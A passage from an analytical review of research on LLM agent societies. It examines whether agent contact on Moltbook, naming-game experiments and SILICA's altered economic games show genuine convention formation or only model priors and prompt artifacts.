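| Contact without briefs | 0.027 to 0.109 | 0.019 to 0.061 |
| Solo with briefs | 0.026 to 0.024 | 0.020 to 0.004 |

The groups diverged when their members talked but not when they wrote alone. The row without briefs is the most persuasive because those agents began as identical copies with identical prompts, yet the two groups came to use different words. One agent in Riverton, in line with its group's view of the budget, ended up calling the money for employee support the "Human Readiness Shield", which we would call jargon in a group of people.

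This is reasonable evidence that contact between agents affects their wording, but not yet good evidence for transmission, since an agent may repeat a phrase only because the recent conversation is in its prompt. Replacing the members one by one would show whether the jargon persists after the original members are gone. The researchers also made this comparison after collecting the data and call it descriptive, so somebody should repeat it with the prediction written down beforehand.

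### Whether agents on Moltbook respond to each other

Nobody can rerun Moltbook without contact between agents, but researchers have used its archive to approximate that missing control. They check whether comments fit the posts they answer better than they fit other posts, and whether agents change after interacting.

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, studied 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from the site's first three weeks. For about 50,000 comments, they calculated the share of meaningful words that each comment had in common with its post, then subtracted the average share for ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of comments had no distinctive vocabulary in common with their post. Some of these may have discussed the same subject in other words, so the researchers also compared embeddings. Of the comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were noticeably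 closer to it in meaning than to random posts.

Comparing a comment with random posts resembles a scrambled-message control carried out after the fact, but unlike the experiment, it can be biased by agents choosing which posts to comment on. An agent that writes about cryptocurrency everywhere and mostly comments on cryptocurrency posts would seem responsive even if it ignored what the posts said. Correcting for this would make the site look even less responsive.

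Only 5% of comments replied to another comment, but these replies were much more closely related to the text they answered. Only 27% of them shared no words with it, compared with 56% of comments made directly on posts. Longer comments were also more specific. An average over the whole site therefore hides a small part where agents did respond to each other, and a search for culture should start there.

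Shekkizhar and Earle also had a model judge 2,000 comments, and it labelled 28% as spam and 22% as off-topic. These percentages don't apply to the site as a whole, because the researchers chose three quarters of the sample from comments that were no more similar to their own post than to random posts.

In a larger dataset of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads and that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. The 85.6% figure may be too high, because their program collected only some of the deeper replies. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, though a joke or a greeting would also count as unconnected.

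They report the overlap in vocabulary as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another, and take these low figures as further evidence that agents ignore the posts they comment on. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined. A comment of 10 different words, all taken from a post with 150 different words, would score only 6.7%.

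An agent can comment on a post without being changed by it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines AI socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond what the agent's own drift and outside events would produce. The paper uses embeddings to look for three signs of socialization.

Agents with at least ten posts changed modestly between the first half of their posts and the second. They changed in unrelated directions and were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

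They then tested whether agents learned from votes by checking if an agent's next ten posts moved towards the most popular of its previous ten and away from the least popular. The results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts. However, the votes gave agents little to learn from. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, and text length had almost no relation to the number of upvotes. Many groups of ten must have had several posts tied for least popular. The test therefore shows that votes didn't shape the posts, but not that agents would ignore a clearer signal.

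The third test is the most relevant to transmission. Each time an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues measured how similar that post was to the agent's previous 20 posts and to its next 20. If the post influenced the agent, the later posts should be more similar to it. On average they weren't, and the change in similarity was about the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

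This is good evidence against strong, general influence through commenting, but weaker evidence against cultural transmission. Agents also read posts they don't comment on, so some of the random posts may have influenced them too. Agents may prefer to comment on posts that resemble what they are currently writing about. Their later posts would then tend to move away from that subject, which could hide a small influence. And an average over 20 posts is too coarse to detect a single borrowed word. The word *isnād*, for example, spread widely even though most agents on the site hardly changed.

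Li's team concludes that the agents' development seems to come from their model or initial prompt. The archive can't establish this, because it contains no isolated agents with the same models and prompts for comparison. The archive would also look similar if agents were mainly following their owners' new instructions or the platform's changing rules.

Researchers who run their own agents on Moltbook could supply the missing comparison by starting pairs of agents with identical prompts and memories. In half of the pairs, both agents would read the live site. In the other half, one agent would read the live site and the other would read an equal number of archived posts from an earlier week, with the dates changed. All the agents would post on the same schedule, and none would see replies to its own posts. If the agents in the second group of pairs diverged faster than those in the first,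 the posts they read had changed what they wrote.

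## Testing conventions with arbitrary names

Investigators need isolated agents and scrambled messages largely because a model's prior makes some slogans and religions more likely than others. They can also reduce the prior's influence by choosing a task where it makes no answer much more likely than the others. Suppose 24 agents have to agree on a letter of the alphabet. A model may have learned from its training text that agreeing is a good idea, but the text contains no obvious reason to choose Q over M. If the group still settles on one letter, contact between the agents probably produced the agreement.

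This reasoning underlies the experiment that Barrie and Törnberg disputed in 2025. A closer look at the results makes their dispute easier to judge, because letters are less arbitrary to a model than they seem.

### The naming game

In the classical naming game, simple software agents try to agree on a name for an object. Each agent keeps a list of words. At every step two agents meet, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener's list also contains the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. Each agent sees only its own meetings, yet simulated groups end up with a single word. People who play similar games in the laboratory have also settled on shared names.

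Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the simple agents with language models. Each run had 24 copies of one model. The software repeatedly picked two at random and prompted each to choose one letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It showed both players' letters and the points scored in each of the agent's last five meetings. It did not mention a group or say that partners changed. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting, so the agents could not agree simply by picking the first one.

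With all four models, whole groups came to use the same letter. Groups running on Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed by about population round 15, while groups on the older Llama-2-70b took longer. In later papers the researchers count one population round as N meetings for a group of N agents. By that count, 15 rounds in a group of 24 are 360 meetings, or about 30 per agent. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

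An agent with an empty memory provides the no-interaction baseline. If all ten letters are equally likely, two isolated agents match one time in ten, so agreement across the whole group requires interaction. But when the list contained the full alphabet, Llama-3 agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups settled on A, so that convention came mostly from the model's existing preference.

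The main experiment left out the letter A, but single agents running on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 still significantly favoured some of the ten letters used. Llama-2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference.

### How a group comes to prefer M

Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, to find out where a group's preference comes from. They first tested agents with empty memories thousands of times, then ran 40 groups with each model.

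| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The researchers call this collective bias, a group's preference for one option that its members do not show when tested alone. The Llama-3 result is the most surprising, because single agents leaned very slightly towards Q but every group chose M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because 40 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. When Llama-3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, which is also compatible with chance. When they chose between X and Y, all 40 settled on X.

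The bias appears by an agent's third meeting. The researchers measured what a Llama-3.1 agent chooses after each likely history. In the table below, "Q/M" means the agent played Q and its partner played M. Each row pairs a history with its mirror image, which has the two letters swapped.

| History | Chooses M next | Mirror image | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/M | 99.0% | Q/Q | 99.7% |
| Q/M | 95.1% | M/Q | 99.5% |
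| M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 98.9% |
| Q/M, then M/M | 100.0% | M/Q, then Q/Q | 99.6% |
| Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | M/M, then M/Q | 84.1% |
| M/Q, then Q/M | 84.8% | Q/M, then M/Q | 45.1% |

If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal, and after one meeting they nearly are. An agent repeats a letter that worked and otherwise switches to its partner's. The overall chance of choosing M is 48.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

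After two meetings, the chance of choosing M, averaged over the eight possible histories, rises to 56.3%. The last row accounts for almost four fifths of the excess over half. It describes agents that failed, switched to their first partner's letter and then failed again. These agents switch to their second partner's letter 85% of the time if it was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. Agents then meet M more often, which gives them more successes with M and more reason to keep it.

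The fifth row shows how this moves a group. Suppose agents always copied their partner after a failure. An agent playing M and an agent playing Q would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would stay the same. But an agent that has had one success with Q switches to M 93.6% of the time, and an agent that has had one success with M keeps it 15.9% of the time. Before the mismatch, one of the two was playing M. Afterwards the expected number is

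0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095.

Such mismatches therefore favour M slightly, and a group has hundreds of meetings in which small advantages can build up.

The lopsided reactions behind collective bias are therefore already present in a single model. Interacting with other agents brings them out by giving the model a history to react to, and an investigator can do the same by writing an invented history into its prompt. Testing agents only with an empty memory underestimates the prior's influence, so a study of conventions should also test single agents with invented histories, including mirror images like those above.

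The bias does not come from training as an assistant, because it also appears in the base version of Llama-3.1, which had learned only to continue text. When the researchers repeated the measurement with two random six-character strings in place of letters, this model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63% of the time after one meeting. It also played poorly, repeating the less favoured string only 47% of the time after a success with it. The result shows that a base model can have a bias that depends on its history, but not that a group of base models would form a convention.

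### Committed minorities

Once a group had settled on a convention, Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly it held by introducing agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the critical mass, the smallest number of these committed agents that could make everyone else switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
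| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In experiments with people, about 25% of a group has to push for a new convention before the rest adopt it. Theoretical models put this threshold anywhere from 10% to 40%. The threshold for Claude is close to the human figure, but for Llama-2 it is two thirds of the group.

The zero in the table is correct. When every Llama-3.1 agent remembered only successful meetings with Q, the group still switched from Q to M without any committed agents.

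The rows are not strictly comparable because the Llama-3 groups were larger, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran three trials per condition with Llama-3 but ten with the other models. But the difference between letters within one model is large, so a single critical mass for "language-model agents" would mean little. One stubborn agent can matter when agents remember so few meetings, because the old convention survives only in those memories and a few failures can displace it.

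### The pruning objection

Barrie and Törnberg make two separate objections. The first is that the experiment's code includes the classical game's deletion rule, which reduces an agent's list to the matched word after a match. If the software removes the alternatives, the model trivially picks the same word again.

Ashery and colleagues describe the deletion rule only for the theoretical model with which they compare their results. The language-model agents see every available letter in each prompt, along with a history that includes their failures. The agents' choices fit this description. After a success with M, Llama-3.1 still chose Q 1% of the time, which would be impossible if the software had removed Q.

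The reply leaves some doubt, however, about whether the rule limits what the models can choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues, the same three researchers, do not deny that the code contains the rule. They call it an integral part of the naming game and say they implemented it accordingly, but they don't explain its effect on the models' choices. The code is public, so somebody could delete the disputed line, rerun the experiment and see whether the results change.

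They also answer that a deletion rule treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q in all 40 groups. This is a good answer about collective bias, but it does not address the agreement itself, which the objection was about.

Another experiment shows what the setup would look like if the objection were right. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the deletion rule into their software. One agent proposes a word, w, and the listener's model sees its own list and answers yes or no to "Do we add w to the list?" If it answers yes, the software reduces both agents' lists to that word. The prompt doesn't mention a game, points or a partner.

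Two numbers describe the listener. One is π, the chance that it says yes to a word already on its list, and the other is φ, the chance that it says yes to a word that isn't. The classical game has π = 1 and φ = 0. For a large group choosing between two words, De Nobili and colleagues derive that the group moves towards agreement if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

A listener that never accepts a strange word (φ = 0) therefore needs to recognise its own words only a little more than a third of the time. Groups running on small Llama and Mistral models reached agreement, as did most groups on Phi-3. At the lowest randomness setting, however, Phi-3 groups still had about seven words left after tens of thousands of steps.

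In this set-up, agreement is weak evidence about the models, because the software produces much of it and the models can reach it even when the listener is careless. Barrie and Törnberg's reasoning about deletion rules is sound, but it doesn't seem to apply to the experiment they criticised.

### Whether the models recognise the game

The second objection is data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, including one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that play would converge. The models described the game's structure without calling it the naming game.

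A model that can describe a game when asked may not use that knowledge when playing, and the question implied that there was a theory to find. But the friends-and-enemies experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles* showed that recognition can affect behaviour, so the objection needs an answer.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models misunderstand the situation. They asked several models, five times each, whether each model was facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. This is weak evidence by itself, because the prompt describes two players, but it is more useful when combined with the models' advice to stick with the first letter that works. That advice suits two players who only ever play each other. In a group of 24, however, one pair might match on Q and another on M, and if all four agents stuck with their letters, the group would never agree. The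 strategy that models describe when questioned therefore can't have produced the agreement.

A weaker version of the objection survives. A model may have learned from its training text to play whatever its recent partners have played. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that such a rule describes the agents in their own naming game well. Game theorists call it Fictitious Play. The player counts how often partners have used each letter, treats the shares as probabilities and picks the letter with the best expected score. With the payoffs used here, a letter that partners have played in a share b of remembered meetings is worth

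100b − 50(1 − b) points.

If three of the last five partners played M, M is worth 40 points and a letter that one partner played is worth −20. Agents that pick the letter worth more can reach agreement without knowing that a group exists. On this account, training supplied the rule, and contact between agents turned their separate uses of it into one convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that models may have learned that it is sensible to repeat a success, but say this isn't a problem for them. They are right if they claim only that local contact produced group-wide agreement, but would be wrong if they claimed that the agents had worked out how to coordinate.

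The reply also argues that if the models were bound to settle on a predetermined letter, a committed minority of agents that always choose another letter could not change the outcome. The minority's success does rule out a predetermined letter, but the models could still know the game, because a player who keeps meeting partners who choose J should switch to J. The reply claims that a model that knew the game would keep using the established letter, but that makes sense only while most partners still use it.

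The Llama-3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any pressure are better evidence against textbook play. Dropping a letter after five successes in a row loses points and is not a sound move under any standard account of coordination. But the same result undermines the assumption that the letters are arbitrary, because this model was so strongly biased toward M that a working agreement on Q could not last.

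### The same list in the same order

A later study shows how easily agreement on an arbitrary name can come from the prompt. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used a test suite called SILICA to run several classic experiments, including a naming game, on twelve openly available models small enough for one consumer graphics card. This naming game also had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. A convention counted as established when the agents' names matched in at least 95% of the last 50 meetings.

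Ten of the twelve models usually formed conventions, and six did so after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf still had the full records for five of these six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Agents that agree from the first meeting have not negotiated anything, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were retrieving an answer from training.

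But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software also recorded the first name on the list when it could not read an agent's reply. A new version gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models took between 75 and 129 meetings to settle on a name, and Gemma-2 took 250, up from 130. All six still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position.

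Bin Tareaf reports that seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. The count of seven is doubtful because Bin Tareaf also reports that R1-Distill, one of the seven, was no slower. R1-Distill's agents did change their choice from A to E, so list order had affected them in another way.

Bin Tareaf argues that the slower runs show the agents had been negotiating all along and that the common list had hidden it, but there wasn't much negotiation. If a group passes the test at meeting 75, nearly all the mismatches must have happened in the first 25 meetings or so, when each agent had met about two others. For a group that passes at meeting 129, the same calculation gives six or seven meetings per agent. The groups then settled on the name they had already favoured. This is better evidence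 that the agents shared a prior, and that contact corrected the exceptions, than that the group chose the name.

The flaw Bin Tareaf found in SILICA does not affect the 2025 experiment. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list, and more thoroughly, giving each agent a new order at every meeting. In their groups, unlike SILICA's, matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally popular before one took over. This may be partly because SILICA's list included A, which Llama-3 strongly favored.

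Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether SILICA's agents formed a convention at all. Phi-3 groups formed one in 90% of runs when each agent's persona was written as a sentence, and in none when the same persona was written as a table. Llama-3.1-8B groups never formed one in the standard version but always did when their persona made them self-interested. A failure to agree can therefore result from the prompt, just as agreement can.

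### Larger groups

With many pairs of words, chance has less effect on which word a group settles on as the group gets larger. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using eleven pairs, most of them socially loaded, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall".

Running thousands of models at once would have cost too much, so the researchers took a shortcut. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have

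(4⁶ − 1) / 3 = 1,365

different memories, counting the empty one. They asked a single model for its chance of choosing each word after every one of these memories and stored the answers. Simulated agents then looked up their choices in the table. Comparisons with live models gave closely matching results.

In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents had, reverse it, or create one where they had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents on four models behaved almost identically, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

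As groups grew, a larger share of runs ended with the same word. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing sizes. Once groups were large enough, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. Two Llama agents were enough for one pair of words, while another pair took about 10,000 Qwen agents.

An equation for very large groups explains why. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

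dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term describes agents that lose memory k after another meeting, and the sum describes agents that gain it. A few lucky matches can push the shares towards the less favoured word in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the shares follow the equation, which has no random terms. All the probabilities come from prompting one model in isolation.

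Contact between agents still matters here, since no single agent with an empty memory would show the group's preference. But an investigator could predict the outcome without running a society. A large group that reliably settles on one word is therefore poor evidence that the group's own history shaped its choice. Small groups are more informative because chance can still affect which word wins, and repeated runs can separate lasting effects of early events from random drift.

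### Memory and network shape

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead connected 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash so that each could meet only three neighbours. They compared eight networks and memory lengths of two, five and ten meetings, with 18 runs for each combination, or 432 in total. They shuffled the list of ten letters for every decision, and the model chose almost evenly among them when its memory was empty.

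Longer memory made groups settle more slowly in networks where any two agents were only a few steps apart, but faster in networks with tight clusters or a few agents acting as bridges. In those clustered or bridged networks, though, different parts of the network often settled on different letters. Agents that linked clusters did worst, presumably because their neighbours on each side used different letters.

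These split groups are some of the best evidence that contact between agents shaped their choices. All the agents ran on one model with the same instructions and no strong initial preference, but neighbourhoods ended up with different letters. A preference shared by all the copies would have pushed them toward the same letter. The evidence would be even stronger if each neighbourhood's letter changed from run to run, because a model with uneven reactions might favour certain letters in certain positions.

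In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested much larger networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the stored choices of the four models from the group-size study. In the sparsest network, where each agent had four neighbours, agents took up to about twelve times as long to agree as when any two could meet. But in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network and at every size.

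Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. In the sparsest network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The reversal became stronger in larger groups, so it was not due to chance.

Network position mattered more when committed agents tried to overturn a convention. In the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if the researchers placed them at random and 35% if they held the worst-connected ones. Researchers studying a real platform would therefore need to know who reads whom before judging how many agents it takes to change a convention. When a slogan spreads quickly, a few well-connected accounts may be enough to explain it, whether or not the slogan appeals to anyone else.

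### How far a letter is from a doctrine

Agreement on a letter lacks most of what drew attention to Crustafarianism. The experimenters supplied the options and gave the agents points for matching. On Moltbook, the agents or their owners had to come up with the beliefs, and nobody gave them points for agreeing.

A doctrine also has parts that belong together. Once an agent has written about a prophet, its prior makes disciples and a scripture likely, whereas choosing the letter M makes no further content likely. This makes letters useful in an experiment, but it also means the results do not carry over directly to doctrines. Ashery and colleagues name conventions about gender and race as a next step. The loaded word pairs only begin to test these, since agents that agree on the word "woman" have not adopted any rule about women.

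Institutions differ even more from these letter conventions. A letter convention needs no enforcement, because an agent that deviates usually loses points. An institution such as a tax or a rota has to work even when a member would gain by ignoring it. It also has to outlast its members, which these experiments did not test because they did not replace agents with newcomers.

The method could still help with richer cases if the investigator builds an arbitrary detail into them. For example, agents planning a weekly festival could have to agree on a day. The investigator would first check that single agents don't favour Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, both with empty memories and with invented histories. If societies then settled on different days and kept them after newcomers had replaced all the founders, the choice of day would be a small local tradition, even though the rest of the festival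 would probably come from the training text.

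## Changing the world so that human institutions fail

A common food store works better under some conditions than others, whereas a group does equally well whatever day it holds its festival. If agents set up a store where one is useful, they may have worked out that it would help, or they may be repeating what they read about villages in their training data. To tell which, an investigator can build a counterfactual environment in which storing food in common ruins it. Agents repeating their training data should still build a store there, and agents responding to conditions should not.

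Many simulations can't distinguish agents that reason about their world from agents that re-enact their training data, because the behavior familiar from that data also works best. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents with selfish or cooperative dispositions try to survive, and cooperation wins in every setting. An agent that cooperates there could be reasoning well or following stories in which kindness is rewarded.

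### SILICA's altered games

SILICA, the test suite whose naming game depended partly on the order of the names, applies this idea to classic experiments. Bin Tareaf ran the suite's twelve models through five sets of games, for a total of 9,115 runs. Each game has four versions:

- C0 is the familiar form;
- C1 has a new cover story and new names for the actions, but the same payoffs;
- C2 has a new surface and shifted numbers;
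- C3 has payoffs under which the published human result no longer pays.

C1 and C2 show how much agents react to wording. C3 is the counterfactual environment. Its changes to four of the games are as follows.

| Game | Familiar rules | Change in C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | defecting earns more in any single round | cooperating always earns more |
| Ultimatum game | one agent offers a share of 100 points; if the other refuses, both get nothing | refusing pays the responder 40 points |
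| 11–20 game | agents ask for 11 to 20 points and get them, plus 20 for asking exactly one less than the other | the bonus is for asking more than the other |
| Naming game | matching names earn points | different names earn points |

The fifth is a public-goods game, in which four agents decide how much to put into a common pool.

To classify a model's behaviour in C3, Bin Tareaf calculates v, the share of its decisions that fit the altered payoffs. The model "follows payoffs" if v is at least 0.70, "follows script" if v is at most 0.30, and is "mixed" in between. "Follows script" is too strong a label, because a model could get a low v by remembering the human result, but also by misreading the rules or always picking the first action.

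### Which offers to refuse

In the standard ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about points accepts any positive offer, but people often refuse offers below about 30. If refusing earns 40 points, that responder should refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above it. An agent that repeats human play from memory and one that calculates its best choice would therefore respond differently only to offers between roughly 30 and 40.

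At first, agents received offers only from copies of themselves, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same offers, with twenty games at each: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points.

The three verdicts work badly on this schedule. Consider an agent that has memorised the human boundary, so that it refuses offers up to 30 and accepts the rest. It makes a mistake only at 33 and 37, which gives

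v = 7/9 = 0.78,

and the verdict "follows payoffs". An agent that refuses everything scores 6/9, or 0.67, and narrowly misses the same verdict. Bin Tareaf recognises that refusing nearly everything can produce a high score, and therefore reports the boundary between refused and accepted offers. In the table, a boundary is the highest offer that a model usually refuses.

| Response when refusing began to pay 40 | Models |
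|---|---|
| Refused 10 to 37, accepted 40 and above | R1-Distill |
| Raised its boundary | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Lowered its boundary | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Had no boundary before, acquired one at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Did not move its boundary | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 |
| Had no clear boundary | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

R1-Distill, the only model in the suite trained to reason at length, made the profitable choice in 98% of games, compared with a median of 61% across the models. Bin Tareaf concludes that it was the only model whose boundary between refusing and accepting offers matched the payoffs. That conclusion may be too strict on Qwen2.5-7B, which loses nothing if it reliably refuses offers up to 40, because refusing 40 pays as much as accepting it.

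Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary because it settled near the human value of about a third. But a memorised boundary should also appear in the familiar game, where this model had none. The model may have responded to the new advantage of refusing but set its boundary slightly too low, which lost it only 7 points on an offer of 33 and 3 points on an offer of 37.

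Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a failure to respond to the situation. But if the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, the model may have been maximizing the combined total, since accepting gives the two agents 100 points between them and refusing gives only 40. To rule this out, researchers have to specify in the prompt whose points matter.

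### Habits that survive the change

The altered prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence of a script. When cooperating was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People tend to defect at the end of the ordinary game because their partner can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, defecting gained nothing, and the model's play in the first nine rounds makes it unlikely that it was simply bad at the game. Three of ten models defected in the last round in this way.

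Punishment is the closest SILICA comes to an institution that does harm. In one version of the public-goods game, agents can spend one point to take three from another agent. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. In SILICA, it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of an agent's endowment. Yet across models, agents used punishment in a median of 97% of runs. Agents seem to keep using this human institution even though it fails. But they couldn't see how their group would have done without it, and a fair test has to let them experience the harm.

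The models also often fail to reproduce the human result even in the familiar version. When people play a public goods game, their contributions usually decline over the rounds, but only one of twelve models reproduced this. None cooperated as often as people do in the prisoner's dilemma. If a model doesn't follow the human pattern in C0, its failure to follow the payoffs in C3 is hardly evidence that it was replaying that pattern.

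Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so C3, like removing a seed, has to have a clearly larger effect than rewording.

### Recognition, priming and the certification ladder

Bin Tareaf added two probes to test whether models remember the experiments. In the recognition probe, a model reads the instructions outside the game and tries to name the experiment. Success did not predict the model's behaviour in any of the games. Recognition is still worth testing with stronger models, which could name about two thirds of the experiments in *The PIMMUR Principles*.

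The priming probe adds the experiment's name to the prompt during play. If the model's behavior then moves towards the published result, the model has some memory of that result that a cue can trigger. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may have no such memory or may already be using it. Bin Tareaf draws no conclusion from this probe in the main text.

SILICA also has a certification ladder, which grades claims.

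| Tier | What a claim needs |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | it holds in the familiar version for at least one model |
| 2, robust | it also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the variations, in three model families, and C3 does not reverse it |
| 3, transferable | it also matches the human figures, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in people |

No finding reached the third tier. The formation of conventions reached the second, and every other finding stayed at the first. Bin Tareaf designed the tiers after depositing the study plan.

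The ladder is poorly suited to distinguishing adaptation from replay. A finding reaches the second tier only if it holds under C3, where agents earn points for choosing different names. But agents that follow payoffs should stop forming conventions under that rule, so a convention that persists looks more like a habit. The third tier requires a match with human behavior, so agents that developed a good institution unknown to humans could never reach it.

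SILICA's models are small, and R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. All the games except the naming game last one to ten rounds, so agents have little time to discover that a familiar strategy is failing. The results are therefore weak evidence about what today's strongest models would do in a long-lived society.

### Telling a default from incompetence

The more recent *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and checked whether they understood the game's incentives. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability p.

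If everyone pays an equal share of the target, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9. Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only cost them money. Removing moral language from the prompt changed little. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

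In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers asked the models which strategy would earn more on average: paying an equal share and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Several models answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet kept contributing the same amount, so a simple failure to compare the payoffs can't explain their play. Their contributions weren't necessarily mistakes, though, because the questions were asked with the original prompt, which told agents that the group "must" reach the target and never stated their own goal. Asking the same questions in the version with a stated goal would be a stronger test.

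A fixed contribution also doesn't mean that the models were replaying the human experiment. Human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high, and the models did not show this pattern. Their equal sharing may come from a general tendency towards even splits or from training as a helpful assistant. Huynh and colleagues call it a "default" and sensibly use the word only to describe the behaviour.

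A study of agent institutions can also use these questions. If an agent knows that an institution does harm and supports it anyway, it is either following a default or pursuing a different goal. If it doesn't know about the harm, its support is only weak evidence about memory.

### Games without a published solution

Changing the payoffs of a famous game leaves much of it recognisable. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes testing models on games whose solutions are absent from their training text. Teo's argument starts from a simple formula:

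human choice = textbook solution + δ,

where δ is the deviation that arises because people can calculate only so much. Models retrieve the textbook solution to a well-known game, so their δ should be close to zero. In a new game they have to calculate, and their errors should reflect which familiar games the new one resembles.

The claim about well-known games fits the evidence poorly. The textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma played once is to defect, but in a study that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The proposed test is still useful. Before running it, the investigator fixes the game's payoffs and names, then searches large public collections of web pages, papers and code to check that neither appears there. Teo would also present the game in at least five wordings and check whether choices depend on earlier rounds and on features such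 as whether the opponent has a name.

SILICA carries out part of this proposal, though Bin Tareaf describes it as carrying out the proposal itself. It is partial because C3 changes the payoffs of known games and the study doesn't report a search for the altered versions.

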